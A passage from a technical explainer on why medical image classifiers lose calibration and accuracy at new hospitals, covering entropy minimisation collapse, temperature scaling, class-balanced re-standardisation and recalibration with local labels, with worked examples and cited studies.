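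Deleting the direction that identifies the hospital from the features removes any shortcut in that direction, along with any sign of disease in the same direction. If $u$ is a unit vector in that direction, the deletion replaces $h$ with $h-(u\cdot h)u$ and changes the logit by $-(w\cdot u)(u\cdot h)$. The logit stays the same if $w$ has no component along $u$, but then there was no shortcut in that direction.

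De Jong and colleagues think that the two probably overlap, partly because hospitals treat different patients, and that completely removing the hospital's influence afterwards may be impossible. The PathoROB results partly support this view. Correcting the images and features, even in combination, reduced the errors associated with the hospital but did not eliminate them.

### When clusters merge

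A hospital with unlabelled images could try to move the features back without changing the head. Entropy minimisation, one of the most common ways of doing this, adjusts the network so that its predictions on the new images become more certain. The entropy of a prediction is

$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$

Entropy minimisation adapts a model to shifted images by making its predictions more certain. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes/no finding, it is 0.69 nats at a score of 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.95. The method relies on the observation that more certain predictions are usually more accurate. Its best-known version, Tent, changes only the numbers that rescale and shift features inside the network's normalisation layers, so the images move in feature space while the decision boundary stays fixed.

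Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, studied when this goes wrong. They trained a ResNet-50 on lymph-node patches from hospital 2 in the Camelyon17 collection, then adapted it to other hospitals with Tent. The table gives the share of patches that the model classified as normal, measured on patches that played no part in the adaptation:

| New hospital | Actually normal | Predicted normal before adaptation | Predicted normal after adaptation |
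|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 4, adaptation brought the predictions close to the true proportions. At hospital 5, the adapted model classified every patch as normal, so it missed every tumour. Before adaptation, the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity there was only 64%. Together with the 85.0%, this implies that the unadapted model detected about 29% of tumour patches and recognised about 99% of normal ones.

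Nielen and colleagues attribute this to merging clusters. Under the shift, many tumour patches crossed the boundary and joined the normal cluster. Entropy minimisation has no labels with which to recognise the error, and it reinforces whichever side of the boundary a patch is on. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit shows why:

$\dfrac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$

Lowering the entropy raises a positive logit and lowers a negative one, so a tumour patch with a logit of −1 moves further into the normal region. If each patch moved independently, 85% would remain on the normal side. But Tent's adjustments apply to all patches at once, and patches with similar features move together. At hospital 5, 85 of every 100 patches pushed the adjustments towards "normal" and 15 towards "tumour". The larger group pulled more patches over the boundary, so the imbalance grew with each update.

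At hospital 4, most tumour patches were probably still on the correct side of the decision boundary, so tightening the clusters moved some of the misclassified ones back across it. The figures for this hospital are less certain. Another table in the paper gives the average of sensitivity and specificity before adaptation as 92%, but it could not have been above about 87% if the model classified 62.8% of patches as normal.

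Earlier work had blamed the collapse on a few images that cause very large updates. To test this, Nielen and colleagues ranked the images by the size of the update each would cause at the start, then adapted the model separately on different parts of the ranking. The results were nearly the same for every part, both where adaptation worked and where it failed. The researchers concluded that large updates are a symptom of the collapse.

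Their remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives each predicted class the same total influence on the adaptation. It divides each image's entropy by the number of classes $K$ and by the share of images that the model currently assigns to the same class:

$L=\dfrac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\dfrac{H_i}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class of image $i$ and $\hat P$ is a running average of the class shares. At hospital 5, a patch classified as normal starts with a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85), or 0.59, and one classified as tumour with 1/(2 × 0.15), or 3.3. Each group then contributes half of the total weight. The few tumour patches that stayed on the correct side have more influence and can help to pull the others back.

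Averaged over all 20 pairs of hospitals, the mean of sensitivity and specificity rose from 87.4% without adaptation to 96.5% with DSBR. Tent reached only 87.9% because its score fell to about 50% for many pairs, which never happened with DSBR. The gains from DSBR were smaller on three other medical image collections, and it made one network slightly worse on brain MRI scans, where the network's performance was already close to chance before adaptation.

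Across the four collections, DSBR raised the AUC by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, and Tent lowered it. Nielen and colleagues explain that entropy minimisation makes all predictions more certain, including wrong ones, which can disturb the ranking. They didn't measure calibration, but a method that raises confidence without checking it against labels could easily make calibration worse.

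The experiments also don't show how well DSBR works when a disease is rare. About half of the Camelyon17 patches contain tumour, so giving both classes equal influence matches their true proportions. If a screening model correctly flags 2% of images, each flagged image gets about 50 times the weight of the others, and a few false alarms could strongly affect the adaptation. As with UPA, the share of flagged images is not enough to tell whether a correction is needed.

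### Why plots of feature space can mislead

Nielen and colleagues' most direct evidence that clusters merged comes from two-dimensional plots. The usual methods for drawing these, t-SNE and UMAP, place images with similar features close together, but they can't in general preserve the distances between points. In 1,024 dimensions, 1,025 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat page only three can. The sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them may therefore mean little, and two groups that overlap on the page may be separate in the full space.

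Before adaptation, the AUC averaged 97.0% over the 20 pairs of hospitals, so tumour patches still usually scored higher than normal ones. This suggests that, for a typical pair, much of the error came from movement along $w$, which a new threshold could also correct. The average doesn't show how the worst pairs did, so the clusters may have overlapped more at hospital 5.

A plot can also make a model look better than it is. In UMAP plots that Carloni and colleagues drew of their slides, the slides grouped by scanner for four of the five foundation models. UNI's plot showed no such groups, so the model seemed unaffected. Yet its predictions varied more between scanners, with a ratio of 0.401, than those of Phikon (0.389) and H-Optimus-0 (0.324), whose plots showed clear groups.

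Measurements in the full feature space avoid this distortion. Training a classifier to identify the hospital from the features, then testing it on new patients, shows whether the features contain a hospital signature. The robustness index counts neighbours to measure how much the hospital determines which images are similar, but it gives the 50th-nearest neighbour as much weight as the nearest. The software package *croma* therefore offers a version that weights neighbours by distance, along with a signed margin that also reports the worst cases. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), this margin ranked 20 models in nearly the same order on different datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90.

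None of these measurements involves the head, so they can't show whether a signature affects the scores. To find out, a hospital can scan the same specimens on both machines and compare the logits. The change in each logit is $w\cdot d$, the part of the displacement that affects the score. If all logits change by about the same amount, the images have moved along $w$, and if the changes grow in proportion to the logits, the images have been stretched. This comparison needs no labels, although detecting merged clusters does. It is practical for tissue slides, which a laboratory can scan repeatedly, but repeating an X-ray or CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation.

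## Why confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

When a new scanner moves images in feature space, accuracy can drop a lot while confidence hardly changes. Four premises explain how:

1. The model computes its confidence from the feature vector with a fixed head, and nothing in that calculation measures how unfamiliar the image is.
2. If the training images of different classes are easy to separate, the cross-entropy loss rewards ever larger logits.
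3. A shift can carry images across the decision boundary and leave them well beyond it.
4. Calibration at the source hospital constrains only averages over source images, so two models that agree on those images can disagree on others.

If these premises hold, high confidence at hospital B does not show that the model is accurate there. The premises don't imply that confidence must stay high, and most of them have exceptions.

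### A model with one feature

Suppose a model uses a single feature $f$. At hospital A half the patients have the disease. The feature follows a bell curve centred on 1 in diseased patients and on −1 in healthy ones, with a variance of 0.5 in both groups. The log odds of disease are then

$\log\dfrac{P(f\mid Y=1)}{P(f\mid Y=0)}=\dfrac{(f+1)^2-(f-1)^2}{2\times0.5}=4f$

so a model with the logit $4f$ is perfectly calibrated. It classifies an image as diseased if $f$ is above 0, which is right for 92% of images, and its mean confidence is also 0.92.

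Hospital B has the same kind of patients and the same disease rate, but its scanner adds 1 to $f$ in every image, so diseased images now centre on 2 and healthy ones on 0. The model still classifies almost all diseased images correctly, but it misclassifies the half of the healthy images that are above 0, so accuracy falls to 75%. Mean confidence barely changes, at 0.91. The diseased images move away from the boundary, and their mean confidence rises from 0.92 to 0.99, which nearly offsets the healthy images' fall to 0.83.

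The correct logit at hospital B is $4(f-1)$, so an image with $f=1$ has a 0.50 probability of disease, but the model gives it a score of 0.98. Among images with a score above 0.9, 98% show disease at hospital A and 82% at hospital B.

Subtracting 4 from every logit gives exactly $4(f-1)$ and repairs the model completely. Temperature scaling does much less because it leaves the boundary at $f=0$. Even if hospital B fits $T$ on its own labelled images, the best value (the one with the lowest log loss) is about 3.1, with these results:

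| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Brier score | Score at $f=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 92% | 0.92 | 0.058 | 0.98 (correct) |
| Hospital B, no correction | 75% | 0.91 | 0.191 | 0.98 (should be 0.50) |
| Hospital B, logits divided by 3.1 | 75% | 0.78 | 0.152 | 0.78 (should be 0.50) |
| Hospital B, 4 subtracted from logits | 92% | 0.92 | 0.058 | 0.50 (correct) |

Comparing only mean confidence with accuracy can miss large errors in individual scores. After temperature scaling, the mean confidence is 0.78, close to the accuracy of 75%, but an image with $f=0$ gets a score of 0.50 at any temperature when its true probability is 0.02.

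### Confidence far from the training images

An image can get a very large logit simply because it lies far out in feature space. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves an extreme version of this for networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most standard image networks, including ResNets, use ReLU.

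A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. In that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost any starting image, under a mild condition on the weights. Temperature scaling can't prevent this rise in confidence, because a large enough $\alpha$ offsets any fixed temperature $T$.

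Hein and colleagues also multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 8.1. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was 1.5.

Most differences between hospitals are far less extreme. Hospital B's X-rays show the same anatomy as hospital A's, and pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images because of this fixed range. Within that range, confidence on unfamiliar images usually fell. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. The last two values are still high for images that belong to none of the network's ten categories.

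The theorem supports the first premise by showing that such a network's confidence need not fall as images become more unusual. It doesn't describe what usually goes wrong at a new hospital. In the one-feature example, the model gives an image with $f=1$ a confident score because the image lies at the centre of hospital A's diseased cluster, which makes it typical of hospital A's diseased images.

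### Networks that take distance into account

Some classifiers do account for how unfamiliar an image is. A radial basis function network, for example, computes its logits from the distances between an image and the training images. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probability when an image is far from the training data.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, ask what a model should output if nothing at all is known about unfamiliar images. They look for the prediction with the best result in the worst case, measured by the Brier score or a similar measure, and find

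$p(y\mid x)=p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{familiar})+p_{\text{uniform}}(y)\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$

where $p_{\text{uniform}}$ gives every class the same probability. If the model's score is 0.98 and the image has a 50% chance of being familiar, the result is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.74.

Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), approximates this behaviour with two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalisation, limits the weights in the hidden layers so that images that differ clearly also have different features. The second replaces the head with a Gaussian process, which produces a mean logit $m$ and a variance $v$ that grows with the distance from the training features. A common approximation then gives the score as

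$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$

With a mean logit of 4, the score is 0.98 when the variance is zero, 0.86 when it is 10 and 0.65 when it is 100. In a test on two-dimensional data, each change alone left the network highly confident about points far from the training data, but combining them lowered its confidence there. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the method, reports that it adds little computing time because it needs only one pass through the network.

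*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested SNGP on biomedical images. A ResNet-18 modified with SNGP and trained on one collection gave less certain predictions for images from other sources than an ordinary ResNet-18 did. This is an improvement only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely, since a model can easily become underconfident.

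Moving the score towards 0.5 also works badly for rare diseases. If 6% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a score of 0.5 for an unfamiliar X-ray is about eight times the average risk. Liu and colleagues call equal probabilities a conservative choice, which assumes that the unfamiliar images are as unfavourable to the model as possible.

In the one-feature example, distance would be a poor guide. Hospital B's healthy images centre on 0, where hospital A's two clusters overlap, while its diseased images centre on 2, farther out than most source images. A distance term would therefore reduce confidence mainly in the diseased images, which the model classifies correctly. The term could help if another feature differed between the scanners, but training on images from one source tends to remove such features, as described earlier. Yang and colleagues show that distances measured in the remaining features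 then respond to a shift almost as little as confidence does. In their tests, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images could also accept more than half of the images from a completely different field.

Evidence from medical images is mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues tested density-aware calibration, which sets each image's temperature according to its distance from the nearest source images in feature space. Under shift, the method substantially improved calibration on mammograms from different scanners and had little effect on chest X-rays. On the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides, it made calibration worse when combined with two of the recalibration methods.

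### How training can inflate the logits

The loss for a diseased image with logit $z$ is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which keeps falling as the logit rises, from 0.049 at a logit of 3 to 0.0025 at 6. If the decision boundary separates all the training images correctly, doubling the head's weights and constant doubles every logit, which lowers the loss for every image without changing any decision. The loss then has no minimum, so the logits can keep growing as long as training continues.

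In the one-feature example, the overlap between the two classes limits the logits. With very many training images, a slope above 4 would raise the loss because the model would be too confident about the 8% of images it gets wrong. But the overlap can be absent from a small sample. The boundary at $f=0$ classifies 20 random images all correctly about one time in five (0.92 to the power of 20). Training on such a sample could push the slope far above 4, making the model overconfident even at hospital A. A boundary that separates all the training images is much easier to find with 1,024 features than with one.

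Developers can restrain this growth by penalising large weights or stopping training early, so the second premise describes only a tendency. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on Stanford X-rays gave underconfident scores on the Stanford validation images. The best-fitting temperatures for those images were between 0.75 and 0.82, and dividing logits by a number below 1 makes them larger. These values are uncertain because the validation set was small.

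The one-feature model is perfectly calibrated at hospital A and still fails at hospital B, so the argument doesn't depend on inflated logits. Inflated logits would make the model fail with even higher confidence.

### Crossing the boundary

A healthy image with $f=-0.3$ has a score of 0.23 at hospital A, so the model classifies it correctly with a confidence of 0.77. At hospital B the same anatomy gives $f=0.7$ and a score of 0.94, so the model is wrong and more confident than before. The same happens to every healthy image with $f$ between −0.5 and 0 at hospital A, because it ends up farther from the boundary on the wrong side than it was on the right side.

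Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in photographs. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as types of animal, using only some of the species or varieties in each category, then tested the networks on the rest. The task resembles manifestation shift, in which a hospital sees unfamiliar forms of a known disease.

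For comparison, the researchers also degraded photographs of the familiar varieties with blur, noise and other corruptions, and chose the severity so that accuracy fell by the same amount. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Collection | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost on unfamiliar varieties | Confidence lost on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 11 | 19 |
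| Living things, 17 categories | 32 | 9 | 19 |
| Objects, 26 categories | 39 | 16 | 23 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 13 | 4 | 8 |

Confidence fell about twice as much on the degraded images as on the unfamiliar varieties in three of the four collections, but it always fell less than accuracy. A drop in confidence may therefore give a hospital some warning when a detector produces blurry images, but less when a sharp image shows an unusual case. The study did not include medical images, and its main networks started from random weights. Starting from pretrained weights reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

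*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) explains why degraded images can lower confidence. When the researchers rotated images or added noise, the features in the network's later layers became smaller. The layers respond most strongly to patterns in the training images, and distorted images contain less of those patterns. When the features are small, the constants in the network largely determine the output, which moves towards the share of each class in the training data. A severely degraded X-ray would then get a score near the training set's disease rate, which is more sensible for a rare disease than 0.5.

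The pattern held across eight collections, including the two collections of living things and objects in the table, but not for images deliberately altered to fool the network. The findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues measured whether predictions moved towards the class shares, and predictions can do so while confidence falls too little to match accuracy.

If low contrast halves every value of $f$ at hospital A, the one-feature model's accuracy remains 92% but its mean confidence drops to 0.84, so it is underconfident. If the difference in $f$ between diseased and healthy patients is halved but the random variation stays the same, accuracy falls to 76% but mean confidence falls only to 0.86, so the model is overconfident. In both cases the boundary is still in the right place, and temperature scaling restores calibration exactly, with $T=0.5$ in the first case and $T=2$ in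 the second.

### Models that agree at one hospital and differ at another

Suppose the model has a second feature, $g$, that is 0 in every image from hospital A and 1 in every image from hospital B, because it responds to something that only B's scanner produces. The table compares three models with different weights on $g$:

| Logit | Accuracy at A | Mean confidence at A | Accuracy at B | Mean confidence at B |
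|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4f-4g$ | 92% | 0.92 | 92% | 0.92 |
| $4f$ | 92% | 0.92 | 75% | 0.91 |
| $4f+4g$ | 92% | 0.92 | 54% | 0.96 |

All three models give identical scores at hospital A, so no calibration or accuracy test there could distinguish them, however many images it used. At hospital B, the least accurate model has the highest confidence. Weight decay would favour the second model because its weight on $g$ is zero, regardless of which model works at B.

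The same applies to real networks, which have far more features. Liu and colleagues state that even unlimited source data cannot teach a model the correct probabilities for images from outside the source domain, unless those images are assumed to be related to the source data. Images from different hospitals are usually closely related, which is why models often transfer fairly well, but calibration at the source doesn't show how far that relationship extends.

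Zhang and colleagues' two networks may be a real example. The DenseNet had a slightly higher AUC for pneumothorax than the ResNet-50 on the Stanford images, but a lower one on the Boston images. To find out why, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Grad-CAM highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 Boston images that the DenseNet correctly scored at 0.9 or more, and in all eight of its false alarms at that level.

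The researchers suggest that the DenseNet had learned where a pneumothorax tends to appear at Stanford, perhaps because catheters inserted on the right side often cause it there. The ResNet-50, whose heat maps were more spread out, raised four false alarms with high scores. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the AUC intervals for the two networks overlap at both hospitals and a heat map can't prove which feature caused an error.

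### Recent evidence of underconfidence

Newer networks can start out underconfident, and a shift may then improve their calibration. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer designs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ConvNeXt, a newer design, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. The Vision Transformer, an older design, classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038.

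On a second set of photographs, collected separately to imitate ImageNet, the expected calibration error of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks, which made the older ones more overconfident and the newer ones less underconfident. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

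Correcting the initial underconfidence can therefore worsen calibration under distribution shift. For EVA, another newer network, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs raised the ECE on the most severely degraded images by 0.034, because it removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift.

A network's architecture is a poor guide to whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. Su and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt from scratch, and on unfamiliar varieties in their ImageNet test its mean confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 61%. Hekler and colleagues' networks had extensive pretraining and regularisation, which probably explains much of the difference. Calibration also depends on how a model produces its probabilities. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), ordinary classifiers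 typically become somewhat overconfident under shift, whereas CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes if its raw similarity scores go straight into a softmax.

These results come mainly from photographs, and Hekler and colleagues warn that such findings don't transfer reliably to medicine. On four medical image datasets, they found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

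Confidence can stay high when accuracy falls, but it can also fall with accuracy or be too low from the start. Even when it stays too high, it may still help rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct. In the one-feature example at hospital B, the model is correct on 85% of the images where its confidence is above 0.9 and on 51% of the rest. A doctor there could reasonably trust the first group more, but would need labels from hospital B to learn that the model's accuracy in that group is 85%.

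## Recalibration with source labels, unlabelled target images and target labels

When a hospital installs a model, the developer has labelled images from the source cohort, and the hospital has thousands of its own images without labels. Reliable local labels may take months to collect. Recalibrating with less information requires more assumptions about how the hospital's data differ from the source cohort's.

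### How developers fit a temperature

Temperature scaling needs only source labels. It divides every logit by one number, $T$, so the score for a yes/no finding becomes $\sigma(z/T)$. Values of $T$ above 1 move scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 move them towards 0 or 1. To choose $T$, developers take labelled images that the network did not train on, keep its weights fixed and search for the value with the lowest average cross-entropy:

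$\hat T=\arg\min_T\;-\dfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log\sigma(z_i/T)+(1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(z_i/T))\bigr]$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$\sum_i z_i\,\sigma(z_i/T)=\sum_i z_i\,y_i$

If every logit in a validation set is either 3 or −3, for example, the model's confidence is always 0.95. If the model is right about only 88% of the images, the condition becomes $\sigma(3/T)=0.88$, and $T$ is 1.5.

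For a yes/no finding, dividing the logits by $T$ doesn't change the order of the scores or which side of 0.5 each one falls on, so AUC and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The fitted $T$ is right at another hospital only if the logits there are too extreme by the same factor. It can't undo a shift that adds the same amount to every logit, as in the one-feature example.

### A temperature from Stanford applied in Boston

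Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network and finding on their 202 Stanford validation images, then applied it to the Boston X-rays without refitting. They did this for pneumothorax and for pleural effusion, and AUC was 0.073 to 0.125 lower in Boston across the four combinations. The table shows what the temperatures did to the Boston scores:

| Network and finding | $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence on errors before | Confidence on errors after |
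|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

The source temperatures brought no visible benefit in Boston. They changed the ECE by at most 0.006, and the Brier score got slightly worse in three cases and stayed the same in the fourth.

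Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence on errors rose in all four cases. With a threshold of 0.5, any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction and leaves the same predictions wrong. The increases therefore follow from the four temperatures and aren't separate evidence about Boston, but they still matter to a doctor who hopes to recognise errors by their low confidence.

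The temperatures may be misleading. Under the U-Ones policy, about 11% of CheXpert training images counted as positive for pneumothorax, compared with 3.5% of the validation images. Scores learned from the training labels would be too high for most validation images. A temperature of 0.805 lowers a score of 0.10 to 0.06, which improves the fit, but it also raises a score of 0.90 to 0.94. If this explanation is right, $T$ was compensating for an error that an intercept would have corrected without raising the high scores.

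Before any scaling, the ResNet-50's ECE for pneumothorax was 0.080 at Stanford and 0.022 in Boston. Zhang and colleagues attribute Boston's lower ECE to its higher disease rate, 5.9%, but a difference of 2.4 percentage points can hardly explain the whole change. Chance would also have inflated the Stanford figure, which was calculated from 202 images in 15 bins.

The network with the higher pneumothorax AUC at Stanford had the lower one in Boston, and no choice of temperature could have prevented this. The order reversed among the 1,669 Boston X-rays that showed a finding other than pneumothorax, but not among the other 147, only 20 of which showed a pneumothorax. The two networks had almost equal AUCs for effusion.

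The DenseNet's heat maps also suggest a problem that rescaling does not fix. For pneumothoraces that the network confidently missed, the maps highlighted areas at the edges of the image or outside the lungs. If these few maps are a fair guide to what the network relies on, dividing its logits by 0.82 only makes it more confident in such errors.

The study involves one pair of hospitals, two networks and two findings. The team also used the 202 images to choose which version of each network to keep, which made the images a poor sample for fitting $T$. The study shows that a source temperature can fail to help, but gives little idea of how often.

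### Blood cells from four collections

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) ran a broader test in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They used 15 pretrained networks, some built for blood cells or tissue and others for ordinary photographs. They left the weights unchanged and trained a new classifier head on each network's features to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training images came from the public Acevedo collection, which was captured with an automated CellaVision microscope. The researchers then tested each head on the Matek, MLL23 and Raabin collections, the last of which contains smartphone photographs taken through a microscope.

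At home the heads were almost perfect. Their macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five cell types and so gives rare types as much weight as common ones, was at least 0.98. On the other collections it ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. The table gives calibration results averaged over all networks and all three target collections:

| Scores | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acevedo, no correction | 0.004 | 0.03 |
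| Target, no correction | 0.35 | 3.20 |
| Target, temperature fitted on Acevedo labels | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| Target, class-balanced re-standardisation | 0.29 | 2.21 |
| Target, class-balanced re-standardisation and source temperature | 0.25 | 1.77 |
| Target, temperature fitted on target labels | 0.07 | 1.21 |

The heads were already calibrated on Acevedo images, so the source temperature was close to 1 and did little to correct their overconfidence on the target images. A temperature fitted on all the target labels cut the ECE to 0.07 but left every classification unchanged, so the error rate stayed the same.

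Assigning 20% to each of the five cell types would give a log loss of $\log 5$, or 1.61. The uncorrected heads averaged twice that, and even the best result without target labels, 1.77, was slightly worse than 1.61. This is partly because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The ECE of 0.004 on the Acevedo test images is probably too low. Sharma and Tapadiva split the Acevedo collection by image because not all the collections identify patients, so cells from one person may appear in both the training and the test data. But this overlap can't account for much of the gap between 0.004 and 0.35.

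### Displaced feature means

Sharma and Tapadiva could not reproduce the failure by artificially changing stain and colour. The largest effect they could measure was a shift in the features' averages. For example, a feature that averages 2.0 on Acevedo images might average 2.6 on images of the same type of cell from another microscope.

To test whether the heads depended on such differences, they deleted the three directions in feature space that best separated the collections' averages, then retrained the heads. Macro-F1 on the other collections rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on Acevedo. The gain was at most 0.05 for the DinoBloom networks, which their developers had trained on blood cells. On MLL23, one of these networks classified 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils. Displaced averages therefore seem to explain only part of the failure.

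A displaced average looks easy to correct without labels. Before training the head, the researchers standardised each feature by subtracting its source mean and dividing by its source standard deviation. At a new site, a program can use the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of a batch of unlabelled local images instead:

$h'=\dfrac{h-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$

Batch re-standardisation removes the microscope's effect if the batch contains the same mix of cells as the source data. Otherwise it also removes part of the difference between cell types, because the batch mean depends on which cells are in the batch.

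Suppose one feature follows a bell curve centred on 1 in neutrophils and on −1 in lymphocytes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The source data contain equal numbers of each, and the head puts its boundary at 0. A new microscope adds 0.6 to every value, so the centres move to 1.6 and −0.4. In a batch with 80% neutrophils, the mean is $0.8\times1.6+0.2\times(-0.4)$, or 1.2. Subtracting this mean removes twice what the microscope added and moves the neutrophil centre to 0.4, close to the boundary.

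### Giving each cell type equal weight

Class-balanced re-standardisation (CBR) tries to measure the microscope's effect separately from the mix of cells. It works in four steps:

1. The head from the source data classifies every cell in the batch.
2. The program calculates the average features of the cells assigned to each type.
3. It averages these class means with equal weight, however many cells each type has. This gives the new centre, $\bar\mu=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_c\mu_c$, where $C$ is the set of cell types that the head found in the batch.
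4. It subtracts this centre from every cell's features, divides by the typical spread within a type, and classifies the cells again.

The table applies the centring step to the example and leaves out the division:

| Correction | Amount subtracted | Neutrophils misclassified | Lymphocytes misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1% | 21% |
| Batch mean | 1.20 | 21% | 0.1% |
| Class-balanced mean, using the head's own labels | 0.48 | 1.2% | 4.0% |
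| Class-balanced mean, using true labels | 0.60 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With four neutrophils for every lymphocyte, the batch mean raises the overall error rate from 4% to 17%. The class-balanced version lowers the error rate to just under 2%, although it underestimates the shift because the head mislabels some cells. The method would fail under a larger shift. If the microscope had added 3, the head would have labelled almost every cell a neutrophil, leaving no reliable lymphocyte group to average.

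Sharma and Tapadiva tested both methods on six mixes of cells from each of the three target collections, 18 scenarios in total. Batch re-standardisation helped on balanced mixes but lowered macro-F1 in six scenarios. The score fell by about 0.07 on a mix that resembled normal adult blood (62% neutrophils) and by 0.08 on one with 80% neutrophils. CBR raised average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.059 overall. The gain would have been 0.098 with true labels instead of the head's own predictions.

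Despite these averages, 29 of the 270 combinations of network and scenario got worse with CBR, and about half of those involved DinoBloom networks. On the mix that resembled normal blood, CBR lowered macro-F1 in 47% of batches of 16 cells and in 33% of batches of 128. The researchers recommend batches of at least 32 cells, but a larger batch doesn't remove the risk. With CBR, a cell's score also depends on which other cells are in its batch, which would make individual results harder to reproduce.

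Black-box shift estimation, which assumes that only the class proportions have changed, lowered macro-F1 in every scenario, partly because it favours common cell types while macro-F1 weights all types equally. CBR assumes that the microscope has affected all cell types in roughly the same way. Score matching and entropy minimisation make other assumptions, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled images which assumption is true.

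CBR lowered the ECE from 0.35 to 0.29, or to 0.25 when combined with the source temperature. The combination helped in 43 of 45 pairs of network and target collection. An average gap of 25 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still make the scores useless as probabilities. The researchers measured only macro-F1 in the skewed batches, so it is unclear whether ECE would also improve there.

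### Refitting the intercept and slope

With labels of its own, a hospital can correct the scores directly. It estimates the calibration intercept and slope on labelled local images, then uses the fitted line as the correction:

$p'=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z)$

The intercept $\alpha$ shifts every logit by the same amount, and the slope $\beta$ scales them. Temperature scaling is the special case with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1/T$. If a hospital finds an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.6, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.68, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.27 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.06.

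The intercept usually matters more, because a new disease rate or a uniform shift in the logits changes it. A hospital with few labels can keep the slope at 1 and fit the intercept alone. Neither version improves the AUC, separates clusters that have merged or corrects errors that cancel out between groups of patients. The corrected scores also reflect the local labelling rule.

Retraining the network on local labels can do more than adjusting its scores, but it produces a different model. In *Multicenter automatic detection of invasive carcinoma on breast whole slide images*, Peyret, Pozin and colleagues (2023) used 72 slides from a second hospital to retrain a network that detects breast cancer. They call this "calibration", though it changes the network itself. The network's accuracy on image patches rose from 51% to 96% at the new hospital but fell from 92% to 75% at the original one.

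The 51% accuracy is doubtful, because the precision and sensitivity reported with it imply about 93% on that test set. The loss at the original hospital is a reason to keep a separate version for each site, and each version would then need its own test.

### How many local labels a hospital needs

If the slope stays at 1, the standard error of the intercept is approximately

$\text{SE}(\alpha)\approx\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$

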